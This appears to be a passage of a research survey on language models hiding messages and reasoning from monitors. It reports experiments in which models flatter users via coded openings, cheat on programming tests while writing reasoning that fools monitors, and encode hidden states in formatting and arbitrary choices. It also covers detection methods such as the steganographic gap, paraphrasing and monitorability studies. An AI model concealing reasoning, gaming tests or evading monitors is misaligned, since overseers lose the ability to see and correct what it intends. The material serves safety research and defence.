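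Training can produce models that signal in this way. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, trained models to hide a 32-bit secret from the prompt in fluent text, and the most successful one conveyed the whole secret in 78% of tests. They argue that a company should look for this behaviour in the model's internal activity. Simple classifiers applied to that activity identified the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the trained models than in the originals.

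Replay still helps with an untrusted model, because it confirms that the model answering customers is the one the company tested. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect a version with heavily compressed weights within 300 tokens. Replay also confirms that the random draws came from the seed, so the model can signal only through the probabilities it gives to tokens. An agent that broke into its own server to get around this restriction would be the kind of intruder replay can detect.

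## Experiments on teaching models to hide reasoning

Paraphrasing and replay limit how much hidden information a text can carry, but they don't show whether a model could use such information to reason. Researchers have studied this by teaching models to do it, and by training models under pressures that might lead them to learn it on their own.

### A hidden step towards flattery

Roger and Greenblatt gave an early demonstration in 2023, using sycophancy as the unwanted behaviour. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions that had a liberal and a conservative answer. Each question came with a short biography that revealed the user's politics only indirectly, by giving a year of birth and the age at which the user had liked or disliked a newly elected president. To flatter the user, the model had to work out the election year, recall who won and infer the user's politics from the reaction.

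They fine-tuned several copies of the model on 2,000 examples each. Copies that learned to answer immediately agreed with the user 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Other copies learned to begin with a bland sentence about weighing the question carefully. Each of the 18 possible elections had its own version of this sentence, so the model could work out the year, write the matching sentence, and then use it to choose an answer. These copies agreed with the user 80% of the time, though a reader would have noticed only a polite opening.

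Roger and Greenblatt trained further copies to begin with one of the 18 sentences at random, to test whether the opening helped only by giving the model more computation before it answered. These copies did no better than the ones that answered at once, so the improvement depended on the match between sentence and year. The 80% is an average over six training runs, in two of which the model never learned to use the code accurately.

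A choice among 18 sentences carries at most 4.2 bits, so even a small hidden message can help a model complete a step it otherwise couldn't. But the researchers supplied the code, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would invent one. Roger and Greenblatt thought it unlikely that models of the time were hiding reasoning in mathematics and logic problems. Earlier in 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found that the exact phrasing of a model's reasoning on such problems made little difference to its performance. If the model had been storing information in its wording, rewording the reasoning should have made the model less accurate.

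Ordinary training could give a model an incentive to hide its reasoning. Developers reward correct answers, but they may also penalise some of the reasoning behind them because it is too long or users dislike it. The model can then score best by continuing to use that reasoning but hiding it.

### Penalties on visible reasoning

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of pressure in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). Their model could cheat on programming tasks by getting round the tests instead of solving the problem. When they penalised it for reasoning about cheating, that reasoning disappeared from its chain of thought, but the cheating continued. Skaf et al. and Schulz et al. both point out that nobody showed that the remaining text contained the missing reasoning in another form. The model may have been able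 to cheat without writing any reasoning down.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ran a similar programming experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model saw two of the three tests for each program and could earn full reward with code that passed only those two. It earned less if a monitor that read its reasoning suspected cheating. For about the first 400 training steps, the model cheated less. It then learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to cheating.

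In two other tests, the reasoning became misleading even without a penalty from a monitor. One test used hard mathematics problems and a scoring program that wrongly accepted any negative number. The researchers hinted at this loophole in the prompt. The model learned to write working that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then answer with a negative number. Adding the monitor's penalty made the reasoning more misleading.

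This kind of cheating needs no secret calculation, since any negative number works. The text may have contained nothing to decode. A company could therefore become unable to see what a model intends well before the model learns any steganography.

Later training can undo some of this damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded a model for reasoning that made its own output more predictable. For each prompt x, the model writes n pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for reasoning z and output o is

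r = (1/|o|) × [log π(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σ π(o | x, zₖ))],

where |o| is the length of the output, π is the probability that the model assigns to it, and the sum runs over all n pieces of reasoning. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the part in square brackets is log₂(0.8/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Reasoning that would fit any output equally well earns nothing.

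A private code could earn this reward too, because the model can predict its output from a coded plan as well as from a readable one. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving existing text a new meaning. They started with a model that cheated on 86% of programming tasks, while the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the extra training, the model cheated on about 27% of tasks, and the monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating. Most of the benefit came from the model cheating less often.

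### Substitutes for forbidden words

Skaf and colleagues tested whether a model would go on using reasoning that it had learned to disguise, a question Baker and colleagues had left open. In one task, a small model had to multiply two numbers, and a filter for forbidden strings penalised it for writing the multiplication sign. The model switched to a word with the same meaning. The researchers extended the filter's list twice, finally to about 70 strings, and each time the model found an equivalent that the list had missed, though a person could still have followed the working.

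The researchers looked more closely at the coin-flip task, where the model had replaced "Heads" and "Tails" with arbitrary letters. They wrote the first line of the model's reasoning and always used the same letter in it, regardless of the coin's actual state. Accuracy fell from 98% to 56% with one letter and 55% with the other, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they wrote the same opening without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. The model was evidently reading its substitute letters and continuing from whatever state they indicated.

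A third task tested whether the habit would spread. The model answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed, and lost reward for using certain names. It began to replace them with nicknames, initials and other substitutes, and did the same with names that had never appeared in training. Skaf and colleagues worry that a penalty on something trivial, such as swearing, could teach a general habit of concealment that later extends to serious misbehaviour. They did not test this, and it would be a much larger step than spreading from some names to others.

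Even the code for the coin was hard for the model to find. It learned the code in only one of the three final training runs, although the researchers had tuned the training extensively to encourage exploration. It learned faster when the prompt suggested a substitution, or when the researchers mixed ready-made solutions into its training. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a forerunner of the published study, reports that the researchers were surprised by this difficulty. The paper suggests that a model facing a weak monitor will tend to try synonyms and misspellings before it finds a true code.

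### Separating the skills

None of this training pressure had produced a model that hid its reasoning in text about something else. Schulz and colleagues tested how hard that skill is to learn. They told their models to hide reasoning, or trained them to do it, so that the results would reflect ability rather than inclination. They also switched off the chain of thought and had the models hide reasoning in their answers, because models have limited control over what they write in a chain of thought and might have looked less able than they were.

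Each test combines an ordinary question with a simple side calculation. In the easiest calculation, the model starts in state 0 and reads a list of instructions, where 1 means "switch" and 0 means "stay". The instructions 1, 1, 0, 1 produce the states 1, 0, 0, 1. In a harder one, the model follows a ball hidden under one of five cups as the cups change places. The model has to record every state in its text, usually through small formatting features, and then give the final state on a separate line.

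| Behaviour | Where the recorded values come from | Must the text look ordinary? |
|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | The prompt supplies them | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | The model works them out | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | The model works them out | Yes |

Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored how out of place the text looked on a scale from 1 to 10. Schulz and colleagues did not give it the code, and they note that a monitor given the code could have read most of the hidden values directly.

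A model may get the final state right by tracking the states internally instead of reasoning through its text. The researchers therefore measured each model's accuracy when it had to answer immediately, without writing any working. Hidden text counts as useful only if it raises accuracy above this baseline. Using five cups makes the comparison more informative, because computer scientists believe that a model of fixed size can track them internally for only a limited number of moves.

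In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden state correctly 75.6% of the time when told to hide its working, compared with 72.1% without that instruction. Schulz and colleagues noticed that the instruction also explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt did, so they added the missing explanation to the baseline and repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. With the better of two codes, two models still gained about four or five percentage points, but the researchers could decode the hidden states from the text no better than chance. They suspect that the instruction helped by making the models take the problem one move at a time, though they did not test this.

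### What prompting could elicit

Schulz and colleagues first gave eight leading models a description of the code and two worked examples. Several models could pass on ten supplied values accurately without arousing the monitor's suspicion. In the task with five cups, the models had to work out the values themselves, and none could be both accurate and inconspicuous. The models recorded the first few states correctly and then did no better than guessing.

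This pattern suggests that the models worked out a few states internally and wrote them down, which is only messaging. To continue, a model would have had to read each state back and use it to compute the next. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eight models, improved at openly encoded reasoning when it saw more examples, but up to five examples did not improve its steganographic reasoning.

Karpov found the same gap with different tasks. In one test, 34 models had to hide a given sequence of numbers in an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced every sequence of eight single digits correctly, and a monitor did not notice messages of this type. When the sequence had 50 digits, the model got only 12% of the numbers right. Accuracy rose across successive Claude Opus models, but the newer GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often.

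Karpov then asked five models to solve a hidden problem while answering an unrelated question, and let them write coded notes in the answer. For comparison, the same models wrote 400 full stops before answering, which gave them extra computation but no place to record intermediate results. The models solved 211 problems only with the full stops and 25 only with hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning was at some disadvantage because it also had to get past a monitor, but the models did no better with coded notes than with full stops.

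### Learning from rewards and from examples

Because prompting may not bring out everything a model could learn, Schulz and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely by rewarding it. They rewarded Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, for each hidden state it recorded correctly, and reduced the reward if the text looked suspicious. The calculation had only five steps, each of which either switched the state or left it the same.

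The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about 100 training steps. Its accuracy at steganographic reasoning was still only 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It always recorded the first state correctly but was close to guessing from the third onwards. The penalty for looking suspicious can't explain this, because the same penalty applied to messaging.

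In case they had chosen an awkward code, the researchers let the model design its own. It reached 98% accuracy at encoded reasoning and 99% at messaging within 140 steps. Its accuracy at steganographic reasoning stayed between 54% and 59% from step 100 until the last test, at step 280.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces by chance. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this limit by training the model on examples that use the code correctly. Schulz and colleagues trained six models this way on two calculations, the five cups and a running total that kept only the remainder after division by three. They counted the training steps each model needed to record 95% of the states correctly.

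| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Five cups: messaging | Five cups: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
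| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models learned steganographic reasoning in six of the eleven cases, taking between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as they took to learn messaging. Two of the five failures are weaker evidence than the others, because Inkling, the largest model, and Qwen with the five cups had only twice as many steps as they had needed for messaging. The models in the other three failures had about ten times as many.

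The skill could also appear suddenly. Qwen got no complete sequence of running totals right until step 4,300, and fewer than 10% right until about step 9,500. It then passed 90% within roughly 900 steps. A company that tested the model at step 9,000 would have found almost no sign of reliable hidden reasoning, so occasional tests during training could give false reassurance.

### A task full of arbitrary choices

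All three methods succeeded on one kind of ordinary task, in which the model is given items with weights and values and has to find a valuable combination under a weight limit. Its instructions are to try a series of random combinations and report the best. Since each combination is arbitrary, the model can use its choices to record a hidden state without making the visible answer worse.

With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden state through 24 steps and recorded every one correctly. It gave the right final state 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything first. The other eight models in this test, including Claude Sonnet 5, lost track before the end. With reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen model went from guessing to 100% accuracy on a nine-step version after about 20 training steps.

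That training rewarded the model for each hidden state, which no developer would do by accident. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated it with a reward for only the final state and kept the monitor's penalty. The smaller model made no progress in 40 steps, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% accuracy by step 30. It also learned to record all the intermediate states, although it received no direct reward for doing so.

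This is the most worrying result in the study, because real training often rewards only the outcome. However, the prompt described the code, so the model adopted a method of hiding its reasoning rather than inventing one. Its text also looked much more suspicious than before, with an average score of 5.2, although the score was still falling when training stopped.

Schulz and colleagues attribute the exception to the amount of work a model has to do at once. To reason steganographically, it must read the previous state, compute the next one, encode it, and continue a sensible answer to a different question, all in the computation that produces a single token. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of this. When the visible choice is arbitrary, the model doesn't have to think about the visible task at that point, so the problem resembles encoded reasoning. The researchers present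 this as a hypothesis because they did not design their experiments to test it.

How well models learn to hide messages also depends on where the message is hidden. *StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark, used supervised fine-tuning to teach models 18 methods of hiding messages in text. Models learned well when each hidden bit depended on a local word choice, with error rates as low as 0.2% for one method. They were far less reliable when the message depended on a passage's structure or overall statistics. Small and medium-sized models often matched larger ones on the methods they could learn.

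### Testing whether the hidden text matters

A model might record the right states but not use them, doing the calculation internally instead. Schulz and colleagues checked for this by changing one recorded state and letting the model continue from there. In the earlier example, the instructions 1, 1, 0, 1 should produce the states 1, 0, 0, 1. If the second state is changed to 1, a model that relies on its text will continue with 1, 0, while one that recalculates from the instructions will continue with the correct 0, 1.

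In the two reinforcement-learning runs on arbitrary combinations, 84% and 71% of the later states followed the planted error. On the running total, only 2.5% of Qwen's later states followed the error when the researchers changed the first state, but between 80% and 95% did when they changed the fifth or a later one. The model could apparently recalculate three or four steps internally, but needed its notes for longer calculations.

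Other models gave less clear results. On the same running total, 53% of Inkling-Small's later states followed the error and 24% returned to the correct sequence. For Nemotron-3-Super the figures were 28% and 43%, so it seems to have relied mainly on recalculation. The remaining states fitted neither pattern. Changing a state also puts the model in a situation it did not meet in training, which may affect its response. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence that their successful models used the hidden text good but not conclusive.

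### Simple calculations and stronger models

Most features of these tests made hidden reasoning easier than it would be in practice. The models received explicit instructions or worked examples, and the calculations were far simpler than planning how to sabotage a safety test. A model that fails under these conditions is unlikely to learn to hide more complex reasoning by accident.

The study is less reassuring about the most capable models, because Schulz and colleagues could not afford large training runs and tested frontier models only by prompting, the weakest of the three methods. Only GPT-5.5 succeeded in the prompting test with arbitrary choices, and only the larger Qwen model succeeded in the test with a reward for the outcome. The prompting tests date from July 2026, so newer models could do better. The researchers also accept that there might be an easier code that works in any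 text, although they think this unlikely. They would like frontier laboratories to apply the same training to their own models.

### Room in an answer and in a trajectory

An answer has ample room for a hidden message, and these experiments suggest that models can quickly learn to send one. Limiting the length and form of answers from the assistant that chooses among eight experiments therefore restricts the kind of hiding that is easiest for models.

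Hidden reasoning needs more text as the number of steps grows. The sycophancy experiment shows that one hidden step can fit into a short reply, as long as the useful note comes before the answer. But GPT-5.5's 24-step calculation needed 24 arbitrary choices in a row, so it would not fit into a reply that is only a number, which allows one such choice.

A memo has more room, but most of its sentences have to support the recommendation, so the assistant has little of the freedom it would have when listing random combinations. The 300-step run is closer to the case where hidden reasoning succeeded. If each step is a free choice between two actions, the run has room for twelve calculations of the kind GPT-5.5 completed. Schulz and colleagues warn that realistic agent transcripts are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code, and that monitors should examine them with particular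 care.

These studies did not test whether an agent can hide notes in choices such as file names and commands as easily as in random combinations of items. A file name has to make some sense, and choosing the next command may take thought. Where a choice is truly arbitrary, the company can have its own software make it, for example by drawing the random combinations and giving the agent the list. This leaves the agent fewer places to hide notes, and the company still gets all the judgement it wanted from the agent.

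## Detecting hidden content by its effect on readers

Schulz and colleagues could check whether a model was using its hidden notes because they knew the code and could plant errors in it. A company that suspects a code it has never seen needs a different method. The company also lacks the sample of innocent reasoning needed for a comparison under Cachin's definition.

The company could ask another model whether the reasoning looks suspicious. Anwar and colleagues point out that this model could miss hidden content that looks normal, or flag odd text that is a harmless leftover of training. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes uses strange words in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether they mean anything.

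Another way to detect hidden content is to measure how much a text helps its readers. Hidden information is useful to a model only if it eventually changes what some reader does. Suppose two readers are equally able, but one may know a code for hiding information and the other doesn't. If the text helps the first reader more, it may contain something that only the code reveals.

### Usable information

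Entropy measures the information in a text whether or not anyone can read it. Enciphering a report preserves its information, but a reader without the key can't use it. Usable information is how much a text improves the decisions of a particular kind of reader. A text in French has no usable information for a reader who knows only English.

To measure it, a company chooses a question with a known answer and puts it to the suspected receiver twice, once with the text and once without:

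I(receiver) = score with the text − score without it.

The company does the same with a trusted reader of similar ability, which Anwar and colleagues call the Sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver).

A normalised gap of 0 means that both readers gain equally from the text, and a value of 1 means that only the receiver gains. The value is negative if the trusted reader gains more, and undefined if the receiver gains nothing.

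When a company examines a chain of thought, the suspected receiver is the model that wrote it, so the company already has both readers. In most experiments, Anwar and colleagues gave each reader the question and the reasoning and told it to answer without further reasoning. They counted a reader's gain as zero if the text lowered its score, because a sensible reader could have ignored the text.

### The coin-tracking example

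Anwar and colleagues made three versions of a small model that tracks a coin through a series of flips, and trained two of them with penalties like those Skaf and colleagues used. The plain version writes "Heads" and "Tails". The two-word version uses one code word for each side, and the four-word version uses two. The researchers supplied the code words, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would invent them.

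The four-word version's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points, about as much as possible when guessing is right half the time. The same reasoning raised the two-word version's accuracy by 37 points. The gap is therefore 15 points, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29, meaning the two-word version gained 29% less from the text than the four-word version did.

The plain version gained almost nothing from the same text, so the normalised gap was 0.92. In a separate measurement of this pair, the gains were 51.2 and 3.5 points, giving a normalised gap of 1 − 0.035/0.512 = 0.93.

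The number of unfamiliar code words would not have predicted these results. The two-word version had not been taught two of the four-word version's code words, and the plain version had not been taught either of the two-word version's. Two words were missing in both cases, but the normalised gap was 0.29 in the first and 0.70 in the second. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a company has to measure how much a trusted reader understands, because it can't infer this from what the reader has been taught.

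The gap depends on how much the hidden information improves a decision, not on its length in bits. The final state of a coin, for example, is a single bit, but a secret that short can produce a gap close to the maximum. The method therefore complements bandwidth limits, which work well against long messages but badly against short ones.

### Agreement with the older theory

The gap matches the classical definition when a baseline exists. Suppose readers must say whether a text contains a hidden message, half of the texts contain one, and the receiver always answers correctly. Anwar and colleagues prove that the normalised gap between the receiver and the best possible trusted reader is then 1 − TV. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between the probability that a normal text falls in the set and the probability that a message-carrying text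 does.

In the earlier example, an honest assistant names experiment 5 nine times in ten, and an untrusted one names each of the eight experiments equally often. They differ most on experiment 5, by 0.9 − 0.125 = 0.775, so the normalised gap is 1 − 0.775 = 0.225. A perfectly secure sender would match the honest assistant exactly, so TV would be 0 and the normalised gap would be 1.

For other questions, the company needs no baseline. Text that is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text can still produce a gap, because a hidden message is useful only if the receiver acts on it.

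### Ciphers and the size of the gap

To test whether the gap varies with the amount of concealment, Anwar and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on three sets of problems. They used a simple cipher to replace a random share of the words and gave the result to a second copy of the model, while the first copy read the original. Their published gains give the following normalised gaps.

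| Share of words enciphered | Coin tracking | School mathematics | Harder exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap rises steadily, but not in proportion to the share of hidden words. Reasoning is often repetitive, so a reader who misses a fifth of the words may still follow it.

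In a more realistic test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted a backdoor (a hidden flaw that one secret input triggers) in a program. The readers had to find the secret input in the enciphered reasoning. After 5,000 training examples, the reasoning raised the trained model's success rate by 87 percentage points and an ordinary GPT-4.1's by 78. The text looked like gibberish but hid very little from a closely related model.

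GPT-5 gained only 30 points from the same reasoning, mainly because it often returned an empty reply when given the cipher. Anwar and colleagues suspect that its safety training discourages it from processing disguised text. Such empty replies can be mistaken for a failure to understand, which inflates the gap.

With 6,000 examples, the normalised gap against GPT-5 reached 1.00, but the unnormalised gap shrank from 56 points to 24 because the trained model's gain had fallen to about 24 points. A company should look at both figures, because the normalised gap can reach its maximum even when a code has become nearly useless to every reader.

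### The question matters

The same text can have a large gap for one question and almost none for another. In a further test on the exam questions, the cipher changed words but left numbers alone. In a random half of the texts, the researchers also inserted a sentence in which the model remarked that it was being tested. With every word enciphered, the normalised gap was 1.00 when readers had to say whether the text contained this remark. It was 0.09 when they had to answer the exam question, because the numbers alone revealed the answer.

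Suppose the assistant hides the date of a surprise audit in a memo about the eight experiments. If the company asks both readers which experiment is best, the gap between them will probably be near zero. To detect the message, the company has to ask about the audit. Zhou and May found that reasoning remained just as useful for the visible problem when it also carried a hidden message, so testing readers on the visible problem alone could easily miss the message.

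Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of questions can rule out every hidden message, because a message can always concern something the questions don't cover. Adding questions never weakens the test, though, since each one leaves fewer messages that could go undetected. They recommend basing the questions on specific threats. For the research assistant, the questions might cover whether an audit is coming, whether anyone is watching and which experiment would expose a flaw.

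The company also needs to know the right answers. This is easy for a coin puzzle or an audit date, but much harder for a question such as which research plan is best.

### The trusted reader matters too

A gap between the two readers can appear even when nobody has hidden anything. If the reasoning is difficult and the trusted reader is weak, the stronger model will benefit more from it. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement that contains no hidden code. A competent reader can use it to answer a yes-or-no question correctly 69% of the time, while a reader that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time.

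*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that it is hard to choose a good reader from test scores. Three small models judged whether mathematical reasoning, some of it with planted errors, was correct. Each model solved about 21% of the problems alone. As judges, two were right about 86% of the time, averaged over correct and incorrect reasoning, while the third was right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On graduate-level science, all three were close to guessing.

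A weak trusted reader can hide a gap as well as create one. When Anwar and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters in this role, plain reasoning raised its score on school mathematics from 15% to 93%, while the larger receiver's score rose from 32% to 91%. The small model gained more because it started lower, so the normalised gap was −0.32. The gap was still slightly negative when the researchers enciphered a quarter of the words.

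They advise using several trusted readers of different ability. If a gap persists even with highly capable readers, hidden content is a more likely explanation than difficulty. A company may not be able to do this for its newest model if every model it trusts is much weaker. This is also the main problem in choosing a paraphraser.

The untrusted model could also do badly on purpose to hide that it gains more from the text than other readers do. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard. Ignoring the reasoning completely would look odd, so the model would have to match the trusted reader's performance. The company can make that harder by using several readers and keeping their identities secret. But the researchers accept that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which weakens this method as it does other behavioural tests.

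### Signals that anyone can read

The gap does not detect signals that every capable reader can decode. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, using a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones. As in their paraphrasing tests, the decision depended only on nationality. Both the trained model and an untrained one could predict the decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy.

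The normalised gap for this question was −1.00, because the untrained model started from a lower score and gained about twice as much. For the question about the applicant's nationality, neither reader gained anything, so the researchers recorded the gap as zero. They conclude that the tone was a kind of code but not a steganographic one, since any capable model could use it.

When there is no gap, an ordinary monitor has a fair chance of noticing the signal if it looks, but the text can still be harmful. These summaries carried a bias that would have led a lender to reject applicants because of their nationality. An open signal may also become private later. Anwar and colleagues based this experiment on one by Farquhar and colleagues, in which much longer training moved the model from a readable tone to a code that an untrained model could not follow.

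The method detected all six private signals the researchers planted in their paraphrasing experiments. A trusted reader that had learned from ordinary summaries predicted only 48% to 74% of the loan decisions correctly, while the receiver predicted them all correctly. Two of the six signals were hidden in meaning, so a test that depends on paraphrasing, such as the one Anthropic uses, could miss them.

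One of the six gaps was too large at first because the trusted reader scored only 48% on a set of summaries written in an unfamiliar style. When the reader rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, its score rose to 65% and the gap fell from 52 points to 35.

### Helping the trusted reader catch up

If the gap measures what a trusted reader can't decode, it should shrink when that reader gets better at decoding. Anwar and colleagues tested this by having the trusted reader think longer about the coin reasoning in the two-word version, and the gap shrank as thinking time increased. The reader might have been solving the puzzle instead of decoding the text, so the researchers told it not to solve the puzzle and checked how often it explicitly worked out what the code words meant. It did this more often when it had more time to think.

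They then trained a paraphraser to close the gap. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, its reward was

reward = −(gap after paraphrasing) − (accuracy the receiver loses).

The second term keeps the paraphraser from closing the gap by turning the text into nonsense, which helps neither reader. The paraphraser has to keep the text useful to the receiver and make it equally useful to the trusted reader.

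| Treatment of the four-word version's reasoning | Receiver's gain | Trusted reader's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 points | 3.5 points | 0.93 |
| Paraphraser trained only to preserve the receiver's accuracy | 51.2 points | 4.5 points | 0.91 |
| Paraphraser trained to close the gap | 51.1 points | 48.0 points | 0.06 |

The trained paraphraser replaced the code words with "Heads" and "Tails". It translated the hidden content, whereas the paraphrasers that Roger and Greenblatt tested were meant to erase it. Translation lets a monitor learn what the model was hiding. But the intended recipient can also read the translated message, so the company has to check the text before passing it on.

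The researchers told the paraphraser that the text might contain code words, but the reward did not reveal what those words meant. The paraphraser learned from how its rewrites affected the two readers. This required puzzles with known answers and a receiver that used the code honestly during training. The code had only four words, and the researchers did not report whether the paraphraser could translate a different code.

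### Conditions for using the test

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for the test. The company must be able to intercept the text and replay it to both readers. It must also be able to see what each reader would do with the text without allowing real harm. The hidden content must affect decisions within the period the test covers.

| Where the hidden content is | Can the company replay it to both readers? | Can it test the decisions safely? | Do the effects appear soon? |
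|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before a single answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A note in a 300-step run | Yes, if the record is complete | Usually, in a copy of the agent's working environment | Not if the note is for a much later step |
| An answer meant for a later instance of the model | Yes | Usually | Only if the test recreates the later situation |
| An answer meant for an unknown outsider | Not to the real recipient | No | Unknown |

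The method is best suited to the reasoning before an answer, provided that the model does that reasoning in the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this as the first of five conditions for monitoring, requiring that the chain of thought exist and that the model need it for complex reasoning. If the model works out a harmful plan internally, replaying its text to other readers will reveal nothing about the plan.

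*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives more reason for hope about such cases. Models in the study used meaningless filler text to do calculations, such as recalling two numbers and adding them. The text showed none of this, but simple tools for reading the models' internal states recovered most of the intermediate values.

Filler could also cause a false positive in the gap test. If the receiver has learned to calculate while it reads a row of dots and the trusted reader has not, only the receiver will gain from the dots, even though they contain no message. The company could check by swapping in text of the same length from an unrelated question. If the receiver gains just as much, the benefit comes from extra computation, not from the text's content.

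In the 300-step run, the company can stop at any step, give the record so far to both readers and compare what they do next. The reliability of this comparison depends on how accurately the test reproduces the agent's surroundings. Anwar and colleagues prove that the gap between the readers can be exactly zero when a hidden message becomes useful only in combination with a fact that the test leaves out. They warn that this matters most for agents with tools or web access, because auditors may be unable to reproduce everything such an agent will encounter. A test at step 41 might therefore show no gap for a note written at step 40 that matters only at step 200.

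Testing every step would also take a lot of computation. The gap is an average over many questions, and a single text is weak evidence because either reader might guess correctly. With the researchers' default settings, the school mathematics test used 1,320 problems, five pieces of reasoning for each problem and ten answers for each piece, or 66,000 answers per reader at every level of encipherment. A company would probably test a sample of an agent's steps to find out whether the model tends to hide information, and check the rest with monitors that need less computation.

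An answer sent out of the company is harder to test because the real receiver is not available. The company could use a copy of the assistant as a stand-in and check whether the copy learns more about the audit from the memo, or from the number "5", than a trusted reader does. This could work if the intended recipient is another instance of the same model, but it could miss a signal meant for an outsider who holds a key that the copy lacks. Even the model that wrote a signal may be unable to read it. The trained loan model, for example, could not recover the nationalities that had determined its tone.

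The company may test the right reader and still find nothing if that reader intends to wait before acting. A later instance of the assistant might read the memo, behave normally for months and act only when some condition is met. The company would have to guess that condition and recreate it in a test.

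## Observations of production models and agents

The steganographic gap and ordinary chain-of-thought monitoring both depend on the model doing its reasoning in the text. Evidence on how much production models do this comes mostly from the companies that build them and the outside testers those companies give access to.

### The case for visible reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that on hard tasks, current models have to reason where people can see it. About 40 researchers signed the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

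The argument depends on the design of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all leading language models. To produce a token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on results from the layers below it. This limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it writes a token. To take more steps, it has to write that token, which then goes back in at the bottom of the stack. If the stack allows 100 sequential steps, a calculation that needs 1,000 takes at least ten tokens, and the first nine must carry forward whatever the later steps need.

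If this is right, the 300-step run could be safer than the bare-number answer, even though it has far more room for hidden messages. An agent that needs long reasoning to plan how to sabotage a safety test has to put some of that reasoning where a monitor can read it. A model that must answer at once has less opportunity to plan, but a monitor can't tell from the answer what planning it did, if any.

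Korbak and colleagues accept that people might not understand the text, because a model could give its tokens meanings that nobody else can decode. Their argument also covers only tasks too hard for the model to do without writing, and that set shrinks as models improve.

### Anthropic's paraphrase test

In 2025, Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tested whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a code in the wording of its reasoning. The researchers collected 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning that had led the model to correct answers, and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them. They then took the base model, from before it had learned to reason at length, and trained one copy on the original reasoning and another on the reworded version. They tested both copies on MATH, a set of competition problems.

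The two copies' accuracy was very close. If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, rewording should have destroyed it and made the second copy less accurate.

A more direct test would reword each paragraph as the model writes it, before the model can use it. When Anthropic tried this, the interruptions seemed to disrupt the model's reasoning. Asking the model to split its reasoning into blocks, with no rewording, cut its accuracy on MATH by 7%. A researcher who saw that drop after rewording the blocks might have wrongly attributed it to a hidden code. Training a copy of the model on reworded text avoids this problem because the copy learns the new style.

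A copy trained on reworded text might do worse only because the text's style is unusual and hard to imitate, so Anthropic told the paraphraser to keep to common formats. Style did affect the results. When the paraphraser handled each piece of reasoning in several chunks, its output was less consistent and the copies did worse, particularly the small ones.

The test could also miss a code. The paraphraser might leave the code intact or change it into a form the copy could still use. Anthropic tried to prevent this by randomising the rewording and standardising the format. The code might also have helped the original model find good solutions, which would remain useful examples after the code was removed.

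Anthropic also trained copies to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both groups did badly, so the model needed the content of its reasoning, not just more time to compute. Deleting words at random was less informative. Removing 20% of the words hurt performance much more than removing 5%, but the effect was about the same for original and reworded text, and a copy may just find text with missing words hard to learn from.

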